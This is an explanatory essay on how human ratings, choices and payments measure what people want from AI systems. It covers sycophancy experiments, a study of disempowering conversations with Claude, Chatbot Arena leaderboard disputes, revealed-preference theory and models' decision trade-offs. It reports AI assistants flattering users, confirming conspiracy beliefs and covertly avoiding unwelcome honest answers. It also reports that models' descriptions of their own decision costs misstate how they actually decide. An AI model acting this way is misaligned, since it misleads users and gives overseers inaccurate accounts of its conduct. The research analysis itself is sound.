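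*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had twelve conversations about personal matters with one of these assistants or had none. The researchers used a second step to remove approving language from the neutral assistant's replies. They chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that approval could do harm.

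Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them. They also felt more understood, and that feeling grew over the three weeks. But they reported being less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group).

The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and the two groups didn't differ detectably in intellectual humility or in how understood they felt by other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation didn't make participants more likely to blame the other person in a conflict. The evidence that flattery does lasting damage is therefore weaker than the live-chat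 results might suggest. Still, a developer who relied on the session ratings would have picked the sycophantic assistant every time and missed the one negative effect the study found.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three assistants, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, when a third would have done so by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. In another of the team's experiments, people rated the sycophantic assistant well above the neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. People can apparently tell comfort from information when asked about each separately, but a single thumbs-up combines the two.

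A person whose partner has just left may want comfort, and then a high rating for a sympathetic reply is accurate. But when the team asked another group how much they would value different kinds of support, people wanted far more emotional support from someone close to them than from an AI system, though about as much practical advice from either. They still tended to choose the assistant that offered comfort. A developer who sees only that choice can't tell whether people discovered they liked something new or gave in to something they would rather avoid.

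### Half a million rated conversations

Participants in these experiments knew they were being studied, and the researchers had deliberately made the assistants sycophantic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic and two outside research groups. They sampled more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

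To find conversations that might undermine a user's own judgment, the researchers had a Claude model grade each conversation for three dangers: the user might come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgments to the assistant ("tell me if I'm a good person"), or hand over personal decisions and actions, for example by sending a partner messages the assistant had scripted word for word. The paper calls this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript seldom shows what the user truly valued or did next. They then compared the share of thumbs-ups in the flagged conversations with the share across all rated conversations.

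Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three dangers got more approval than average. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Approval was well below average when users had visibly acted on the assistant's advice or moral verdict in a way that didn't fit their own values, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs.

The evidence that people rate accurately once they have seen the results is partly circular. The model often identified harmful actions and verdicts from users' expressions of regret, and someone who has just typed that they regret following the advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up. This circularity can't explain the result for false beliefs, which is more troubling. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies after the assistant had confirmed their suspicions, and most of those whose cases the researchers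 summarised still believed in them when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to give a low rating.

The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and users who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it doesn't identify the sentence that pleased or annoyed the user. Someone who regretted the advice a week later and never returned to the chat would count as satisfied. The grading model also made mistakes, though more than 95% of its grades on a test set were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

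Serious cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the model flagged a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. Highly rated code is therefore much less likely to have this problem than highly rated advice about a marriage.

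Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would pass users' preferences on to an assistant. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to undermine the user's judgment, and sampled 32 answers to each. A standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best answer from increasingly large sets of these samples, the same best-of-n method that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used. If the reward model had favoured the same answers as users, harmful answers should have become more common as the sets grew, but their frequency changed little.

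So approval from users doesn't automatically turn into a reward for harmful behaviour, but this reward model didn't discourage the behaviour either, and a developer who wanted less of it would need to add something. The test used artificial prompts, and the model that judged the answers was too inconsistent to rule out a modest effect. The test also covered only one company's reward model, so it is weak evidence about a system that uses users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings directly as a reward, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.

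### Public voting and the fight over Chatbot Arena

Votes on a public leaderboard also affect companies' reputations, which gives companies a reason to pursue votes. Singh and colleagues combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and choose which to release. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before launching its Llama 4 models.

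Private testing can raise a score in two ways. The first is through luck. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and the limited number of votes gives each score a typical error of 10 Elo points. The highest score will be, on average, about 20 points above that version's true level. This advantage disappears if the public score is based on fresh votes. The second is by selecting among versions that really differ. If one version writes in a style that Arena voters like, the company will find it, and it will keep its lead in fresh votes whether or not that style helps anyone.

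Companies could also learn from the votes. The paper estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) shared 29.7%. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on a set of Arena-style prompts. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate went from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper treats this as a sign that companies can overfit to the site, tuning models to its quirks instead of improving them in general. The experiment supports the claim that Arena data helps with Arena questions. Some of that gain may carry over to other users, since the questions came from real people.

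Another complaint is that the site quietly stopped showing some models to visitors. The operator officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that no longer appeared. Bradley–Terry scores rely on chains of comparison, like the one that linked A to C through B, and they become less reliable when models drop out while the mix of questions changes.

The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that had entered its own models and suspected that visitors saw them too rarely. It recommends that the operator publish every score permanently, cap private versions at perhaps three per company, and apply the same sampling and removal rules to everyone.

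LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the paper contained several errors. For example, it disputed a figure of 8.8% for the share of open-source models and put open models at 40.9%, citing Arena's statistics. Most of that gap seems to come from different definitions. The paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number.

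The operator said that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, and The Decoder reported that it denied that privately submitting several versions automatically brings an advantage. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the operator had missed the main point, which is that a company can still pick its best performer and let the other scores vanish. He is right that companies have an incentive to do this. If the published score comes from fresh votes, the operator's reply is a fair answer to the charge that lucky scores stay on the leaderboard, but a company can still choose the version that suits the voters.

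When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in late 2025, it still reported that one provider had tested 27 private versions. In October 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world* cited it in arguing that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well a system handles long tasks with real consequences. The point about long tasks is plausible, because visitors vote after a short exchange and the result doesn't affect them. But unequal access shows that some companies had better chances to find out what voters reward, not that voters reward persuasion.

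Length and formatting are part of what voters may reward, and here a correction is possible. Arena introduced one in 2024. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula, which for length alone looks like this:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB + β(LA − LB))))

L is the length of each reply, and β measures how much extra length helps a reply win votes, whichever model wrote it. The analyst estimates β from the votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A beats B 64% of the time, A's replies are 200 words longer, and every 100 extra words adds 0.2 to the log-odds of winning. Length then accounts for 0.4 of A's 0.58 lead in log-odds, and A would win only about 54% of the time if the replies were equally long. The same method works for headings, lists and bold type.

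This kind of correction handles only features that somebody has thought to measure. A word count doesn't measure flattery or unearned confidence. The correction can also penalize a model unfairly, because a reply may be longer because it includes a warning the user needed. Correcting a leaderboard doesn't change the training data, so a company that trains on the raw votes will still teach its assistant to write long answers.

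### Waiting longer, or asking someone else

If people rate too early, developers could ask them later. The traveller could rate the booking after the trip, and someone who asked for help with a difficult message could say a week later whether they sent it and whether they would send it again. Sharma and colleagues propose training on long-term outcomes, and Cheng and colleagues urge developers to look beyond immediate satisfaction. But in the three-week study, people kept giving the sycophantic assistant good ratings to the end, so collecting ratings over a longer period wouldn't have revealed the problem. Developers need to ask later what happened as a result of the advice.

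Ratings collected later are harder to use. Fewer people will reply, and those who do may have forgotten what the assistant said. Outcomes also depend on much besides the advice. A marriage can fail after good advice or survive bad advice. Users never discover some mistakes. The traveller who didn't hear about the $790 ticket may come home tired and still give the agent five stars, and a user who has accepted a false belief will probably still hold it a month later.

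Experts could catch some of those mistakes. The data-labelling company Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, complaining that voters preferred impressive-looking answers to correct ones. Surge sells the work of skilled raters, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The figure is also suspiciously high. Two people choosing between two answers at random would disagree half the time, so either the votes were almost worthless or Surge's sample or criteria were unusual. OpenAI's testers are better evidence for trained judgment, since some of them sensed a problem that didn't show up in users' ratings. But that is one episode, and the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy.

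Experts are most useful when there is a fact to check, such as a drug dose or a line of code. They know less than the user about what the user was trying to do, and on personal questions they also bring their own values. Sharma and colleagues argue that an assistant can disempower users by replacing their values with its own, even if it has good intentions. An assistant trained on a therapist's opinions about when to leave a marriage could disempower users in this way.

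A more modest fix is to assess different qualities separately. Users can judge whether a reply was clear and answered their question, while somebody else checks the facts. Developers can test for sycophancy without relying on users' approval. To do this, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The forum's verdicts are open to dispute, but a model can't improve its result on this test by pleasing the poster.

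Developers must then decide what to do when such a test and the users' ratings disagree. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users in an A/B test like the new version.

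## What does people's behaviour show about what they want?

Surveys and ratings rely on people to report what they like. Economists often look instead at what people choose. In 1938, Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left them better off.

A shopper spends $12 a week on coffee and tea. In the first week a coffee costs $3 and a tea costs $1, and the shopper buys four coffees. In the second week both drinks cost $2, and the shopper buys five coffees and one tea. Four coffees would have cost only $8 in the second week, so the shopper could have bought the old basket again but chose a different one. By Samuelson's reasoning, these choices show that the new prices made the shopper better off, without anyone having to ask how much they enjoy coffee.

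The reasoning only works if people choose consistently. Suppose the original prices had swapped in the second week, so that a coffee cost $1 and a tea cost $3, and the shopper had bought four teas. In week one they passed up four teas, which would have cost $4. In week two they passed up four coffees, which would also have cost $4. They have chosen each basket over the other, so their purchases don't show which they prefer. Samuelson's condition, which economists call the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, rules this out by requiring that someone who picks x when they could have had y does not later pick y when they could have had x.

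### Choices and their motives

The main argument for trusting behaviour is that people have to live with what they choose, while what they say usually has few consequences for them. Anyone can say in a survey that they want serious journalism, but a person who subscribes to a newspaper and reads it has given up money and time. The experiments on hypothetical payments described earlier support this, since people promised more than they paid. A shop or website can also record millions of choices without interrupting anyone, and customers don't need to put their tastes into words.

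In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1973) objected that people's choices don't show why they made them. A shopper may buy fair-trade coffee because they love the taste, or out of duty despite disliking it. An AI agent that orders the groceries needs to know the reason, because switching to a tastier brand that isn't fair-trade would please someone who buys for taste and upset someone who buys out of duty.

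Motives also affect whether choices count as consistent. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* retells Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, because taking the last one would be rude. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. Choosing nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other breaks the weak axiom, but a polite person who likes apples would behave this way.

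Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't determine whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The shopper who bought coffee one week and tea the next may seem inconsistent, but may have bought the tea for a guest. This is a serious problem for Samuelson's programme, which was supposed to need only the choices.

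### Working out a goal from behaviour

AI researchers face the same problem when they want a machine to learn a person's goal by watching them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the machine finds behaviour that earns it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Copying the behaviour directly would be simpler, but knowing the goal is useful in more situations. A driver's goal of arriving quickly without hitting anyone applies on every road, while a copy of their steering is little use on a road they have never taken.

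People make mistakes, so most of these methods assume that a person usually, but not always, picks what they value most. The standard version is the Boltzmann model:

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, U(c) is how much they value it, and β is how reliably they choose what they value. When β is zero they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the option they value most. Reward models and Arena's scores are based on the two-option version of this formula, but each score combines β and U(c) in a single number.

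In the flight example, suppose the traveller cares only about the fare and the layover, and would pay $20 to avoid each hour of waiting. The $640 ticket with the 14-hour layover then costs them the equivalent of $920, and the $790 ticket with the 2-hour layover costs the equivalent of $830, so the $790 ticket is better by $90. If β is 0.01, the traveller picks it about 71% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−0.01 × 90)) ≈ 0.71. If β is 0.05, they pick it about 99% of the time.

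An AI agent doesn't know the $20 figure, so it has to infer it from past choices. Suppose each of the traveller's two earlier payments of $200 saved 12 hours of waiting. With β at 0.01, those two choices are about 3.7 times as likely from someone who values an hour at $20 as from someone who values it at $10. With β at 0.05, they are about 2,400 times as likely. The same choices can therefore be weak or very strong evidence, depending on how rational the agent assumes the traveller is.

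With enough varied choices, the agent could estimate the size of β from how often the traveller contradicts themselves. But it could never learn the sign. Only the product βU appears in the formula, and

(−β) × (−U) = β × U

so a person described by (−β, −U) makes exactly the same choices, with the same probabilities, as a person described by (β, U). In the example, the first description is of a traveller who dislikes high fares and long waits and usually manages to avoid them. The reversed description is of a traveller who loves both and usually fails to get them. An agent that believed the reversed description would "help" by booking the most expensive ticket with the longest layover it could find.

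That reading of the traveller is implausible, and a programmer can exclude it by requiring β to be positive. But this assumes that people don't reliably act against their own goals, which is false in parts of many people's lives. For example, someone may want to sleep but look at their phone until two every morning. A model that allows only random mistakes will estimate that they value the phone more than sleep, and each further night will strengthen that estimate.

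### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem goes well beyond a reversed sign. They split a person into a reward function R, which records what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. Their first result is that, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward entirely.

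Whatever an AI system does based on its guess about what a person wants, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make the system's regret (the value it loses by not doing the best thing) at least half as large as the worst regret possible. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the system knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The paper's main result is that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward together. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations come close to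 that minimum:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails every time.

A sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include that difference and many others. Even if a programmer wrote down the sensible explanation, reversing both its planner and its reward would give an opposite explanation that is hardly any longer.

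Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't learn these just by observing people. They connect this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares the situation with physics, where two theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same behaviour for ever, but an assistant has to choose which preferences to serve, and that choice may lead to opposite actions.

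In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018), one reviewer complained that it made strong claims about people without any human experiments. The same reviewer pointed out that researchers already knew rewards were ambiguous, and that existing methods perform well enough anyway. Another reviewer thought the first theorem added little to a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues. This reviewer also thought the argument about simplicity assumed, without proof, that a sensible explanation stays complicated even once we know the behaviour. The authors' response about this assumption convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score.

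The reply that existing methods work well enough is right about many tasks. If a robot learns to stack boxes from an expert, nobody minds whether it has understood the expert's motives correctly, as long as the boxes stay up. The reply is weaker when the person is bad at getting what they want or the machine can do things the person never could, which are also the cases where people most want help.

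Asking people what they want helps, but what they say is also behaviour, and interpreting it takes an assumption too, for example that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann are still fairly hopeful, because people constantly judge what others want and when others are being foolish, and they often agree, so they must already share some assumptions. If researchers could identify a small set of those assumptions and build them in, they might be able to learn the rest from data.

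### When part of the user wants to stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) works out what one such assumption implies for websites that judge their content by how long people stay. It starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

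Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who has an impulsive side and a reflective side and sees a series of posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side and takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q. Each item appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, which they call the content's *moreishness*. When an item does appeal to the impulsive side, the user automatically goes on to the next one, even if the reflective side has had enough and would like to leave.

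The visit therefore has two phases. The reflective side enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average, and then the user sits through another p/(1 − p) that do them no good. The expected number of items seen, T, and the expected benefit to the reflective side, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if S would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the formulas give these results as the content becomes more moreish:

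| Moreishness (p) | Items seen per visit | Benefit to the reflective side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that watched only the middle column would see its product improving until the user abruptly quit. The most engaging version leaves the user no better off than if they had never come. But a longer visit can also mean that the user benefits more. If p stayed at zero and q rose to 0.89, the user would again see nine items, but the benefit would be 9 instead of 1. The company can't tell these two cases apart by measuring session length, even in a careful A/B test, because it is the same in both.

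The company in this model wants to make its users happy, but it harms them by treating time spent as a sign of benefit, so removing the advertising wouldn't fix the problem. The company also shouldn't simply make everything less moreish. A funny science video may appeal to both sides of the user, and if value rises along with moreishness, engagement and benefit can increase together for a while before they diverge. A feature such as autoplay, which serves more without asking, is fine for content that users can easily stop watching but less so for moreish content.

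In the model, the choice to open the site is better evidence of benefit than the length of the visit, because only the user's reflective side makes that choice. In practice, people also open apps on impulse, so return visits are a doubtful signal, though still a better one than minutes spent. The model also assumes that users can predict how much they will get out of a visit, and that one visit doesn't change their tastes.

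Its largest assumption is that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise behavioural economists for assuming this when they treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a rational person hidden inside would have wanted. They have a point, since someone who plans to read philosophy all evening and watches football instead may have been wrong about what they would enjoy. But without some such assumption we face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which every account of the person fits their behaviour. We can at least state the assumption and look for other evidence that supports it, such as users saying afterwards that they wish they had stopped.

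### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking system gave people what they said they wanted. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ordinary feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order. Both feeds reflected whom people had chosen to follow, so differences between them came mostly from the ranking.

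The table gives the difference between the engagement and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied for the chronological feed.

| What participants reported | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
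| Reader's view of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site, so their behaviour suggested that they preferred it. But users said they liked it barely more than a plain list of recent tweets, and they liked its selection of political tweets less.

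One explanation is the impulsive side of people that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, but Sen's objection suggests another. Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Someone who replies to correct a lie may be acting thoughtfully but still doesn't want more lies. The audit can't distinguish users who lacked self-control from users whose reasons the system misread. Participants also answered right after reading each tweet, so their answers have some of the weaknesses of on-the-spot ratings.

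Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, and kept the top ten. The new feed was happier and less angry. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Such a feed may suit each reader without being good for politics. The researchers got a better result when they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, though they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

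The audit covers only two weeks more than three years ago, before Twitter became X, so it doesn't show how X ranks posts today. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The audit also measured reactions to single tweets, and Milli and colleagues note that experiments lasting up to three months on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect of ranking on how people felt about the other party. Even the chronological feed reflected past ranking as well as users' own decisions, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has already shown them.

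### A news feed built from stated wishes

In April 2026, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia published *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a study of the same gap among young Americans. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and interact with them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but didn't engage with them significantly more.

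In interviews, 20 of these people used a set of 15 posts to design a feed for an invented person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. The researchers compared each feed with a ranking of the same posts by how much engagement they had originally received on Facebook, using a similarity score that gives the most weight to the top of a ranking. The designed feeds were less similar to the engagement ranking than randomly ordered feeds were (t = −2.819, p = 0.01, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation).

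The participants' rankings matched the engagement feed even less than a random feed would, so they must have tended to give low places to posts that ranked high in the engagement feed. The contrast was clearest in the first few places, where participants favoured trustworthy sources.

The result is striking, but the study was small and rather artificial. The participants were 19 to 24 years old, and the researchers deliberately left out four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the study can't show how common the gap is. The 15 posts were a planned mix of reliable news, misinformation and partisan material, which gave participants plenty to reject. The engagement feed wasn't personalised, unlike a real one, and the data come from late 2024.

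Participants were also choosing for somebody else while a researcher listened to their reasons. That may explain why their feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement feed, whereas Twitter users who rated their own feeds had pushed opponents out. People seem to want more variety when thinking about what a feed ought to contain than when deciding whether to read another tweet from someone who annoys them. One participant complained that after they liked a single conspiracy post, the platform showed them many others, as if they had asked for more. That complaint doesn't depend on the design of the study.

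### Recovering the trade-offs in an AI system's decisions

Researchers can apply the same methods to AI systems to see which trade-offs their decisions imply. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, offered 20 language models pairs of tasks and made each model do the one it picked, following the economists' rule that a choice should have consequences. The models avoided questions whose honest answer the user probably wouldn't welcome. The effect was 310 Elo points, which means a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time.

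Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, but the choices don't show why the models made them. Training a model to be kind might produce the same pattern. It is also unclear whether an unwanted task is a burden to an AI model. Human choices are more informative than talk because people bear the burden of what they choose.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research gave four models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. A model that makes such decisions has to weigh missed illnesses against false alarms, even if nobody has told it how.

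The researchers separately asked each model how likely the illness was, because the same decision can reflect different priorities under different beliefs. Suppose a model puts the chance of illness at 30% and diagnoses it. The diagnosis has a 70% chance of being a false alarm, while ruling the illness out would have had a 30% chance of missing it. If the model is choosing the option with the lower expected loss, it must be treating a missed illness as at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. One decision gives only a limit on this ratio. The researchers used many decisions to estimate the losses for missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals that best explained each model's choices, using the Boltzmann formula with expected loss in place of value.

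Each model was also asked directly what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's stated probabilities, implied the decision the model actually made.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs recovered from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24–28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32–41% | 73% |
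| Llama 4 Scout | 55–60% | 61% |

The models' descriptions of their own decisions generally overstated how much more weight the models gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm. The descriptions were therefore a poor guide to how the models decide.

The comparison somewhat favours the recovered costs, because the researchers fitted those costs to the same decisions they were trying to explain. Some models also deferred nearly every time, which makes them easy to predict but reveals little about how they weigh the two kinds of error. The advantage was tiny for Llama. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may describe themselves better.

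The method still has the sign problem, because Yamin and colleagues assume that a model tries to avoid costs, and a model that sought out bad results and kept failing would look the same. That assumption seems reasonable enough for a tool built to be useful, but not always for a person, such as someone using their phone at two in the morning. The method also depends on the probabilities that the models state, though adding random errors of about 10% to those changed the main cost estimates by no more than 2.5%.

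A hospital could compare the costs recovered from a model's decisions with the ones its doctors and patients think right, and then instruct the model to use theirs. Yamin and colleagues tested this kind of instruction by stating the desired costs in the prompt. The models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. The costs implied by GPT-5's decisions moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Giving the models the true probability of illness also shifted their decisions as if the cost of deferring had risen, although the prompt didn't mention that cost. A hospital that changed the stated costs or added probabilities would have to estimate the costs again from new decisions to see the effect.

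## Can prices and payments serve as the standard?

A purchase shows that a person preferred one option to another, but usually not by how much. If the flight with the short layover costs only $3 more, a traveller who would pay $5 to avoid the wait and one who would pay $500 both buy the same ticket. Measuring their willingness to pay would show the difference. Spending money also forces people to make trade-offs that they can avoid in a survey. Anyone can ask for an assistant that is accurate, warm, fast and private, but someone with $20 a month to spend has to decide which of these to give up.

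Markets offer three standards. Evaluators can judge a single decision by the most a person would pay to get one answer rather than another. They can use what clients pay for finished work to help judge whether a system does whole jobs well enough to sell. When several companies compete, users' choice of provider shows which product they prefer overall.

### An auction in which honesty pays

Simply asking people what they would pay runs into the hypothetical bias described earlier, and in ordinary haggling buyers have a reason to name a low figure. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a procedure in 1964 that removes that reason. Suppose the item on sale is a month's use of an AI assistant:

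1. The buyer states the most they would pay.
2. A computer draws a price at random, say between $0 and $15.
3. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the buyer gets the assistant and pays the drawn price, not the bid.
4. If the bid is lower than the price, the buyer gets nothing and pays nothing.

The bid determines whether the buyer gets the assistant, but not the price they pay. Suppose a buyer values the assistant at $6. If the computer draws a price of $4, an honest bid of $6 gets them the assistant for $2 less than it is worth to them, while a bid of $3 loses them that gain. If the computer draws $7, an honest bid costs them nothing, but a bid of $8 makes them pay $1 more than the assistant is worth to them. Whatever price the computer draws, a dishonest bid never does better than an honest one.

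When every price between $0 and $15 is equally likely, a buyer with value v who bids b gains on average

(vb − b²/2) / 15

which is highest when b = v. For the buyer above, an honest bid gains $1.20 on average, a bid of $3 gains 90 cents, and a bid of $8 gains about $1.07. But a bid of $5 gains about $1.17, so being a dollar out costs only 3 cents. The auction gives people no reason to lie, but it doesn't give them much reason to think hard either.

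### Bids for AI-written text

*Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) used this auction to test whether people would pay more for AI answers with better style. In the study, 117 Americans who had used AI before read replies from four leading models, with the names hidden, to three requests: explain opportunity cost, draft an email to a manager, and help choose between two holidays. They rated each reply, picked a model, and then used a bonus allowance to bid up to $15 for premium access to it. The average bid was $6.70, and about one person in eight bid nothing.

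Karim found no significant link between style and bids. Each extra point on a seven-point style index was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, but the standard error was 65 cents, so the data are consistent with anything from a discount of about 76 cents to a premium of about $1.79. The top of that range is more than a quarter of the average bid, so the study is too small to show that people won't pay for style.

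Ratings of clarity, tone and conciseness didn't predict the bids either, and all the ratings together explained less than 1% of the variation in them. Perhaps the bids mostly reflected how much use each person had for any assistant. Each participant also bid only on their favourite model, so the study can't show how much more they would have paid for it than for their second choice. Bids on both would show that, since someone who bid $7.00 for their favourite and $6.50 for their second choice would seem to value the difference at 50 cents.

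A more basic problem is that the researcher didn't carry out the sales. Participants heard the rules of the auction, but nobody lost money by overbidding or missed a bargain by underbidding. Karim acknowledges this and says the bids are best read as "hypothetical or weakly incentivized valuations". The study shows how to apply the auction to AI answers, but it is weak evidence about what people would pay.

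Ranking AI models by how many people choose them may give a different order than ranking them by how much people bid. More people picked Google's Gemini (35%) than xAI's Grok (31%), but those who picked Grok bid more on average, $8.10 versus $6.50. With only about 40 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

### Turning paid work into a test

Researchers can also start from jobs that clients have already paid for. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer uses more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, together worth over $1 million. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes two kinds of task. In one, the model writes code that has to pass tests experienced engineers have checked three times. In the other, it chooses the best of several technical proposals, and the score depends on whether it makes the same choice as the manager who originally did the hiring.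 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, passed 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, which would have earned it about $403,000. Those scores are too old to be a good guide to today's models.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team gathered 550 projects from experienced freelancers and kept 240, with a median price of $200. Each project includes the client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. People then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.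 The main score is the *automation rate*, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the human's.

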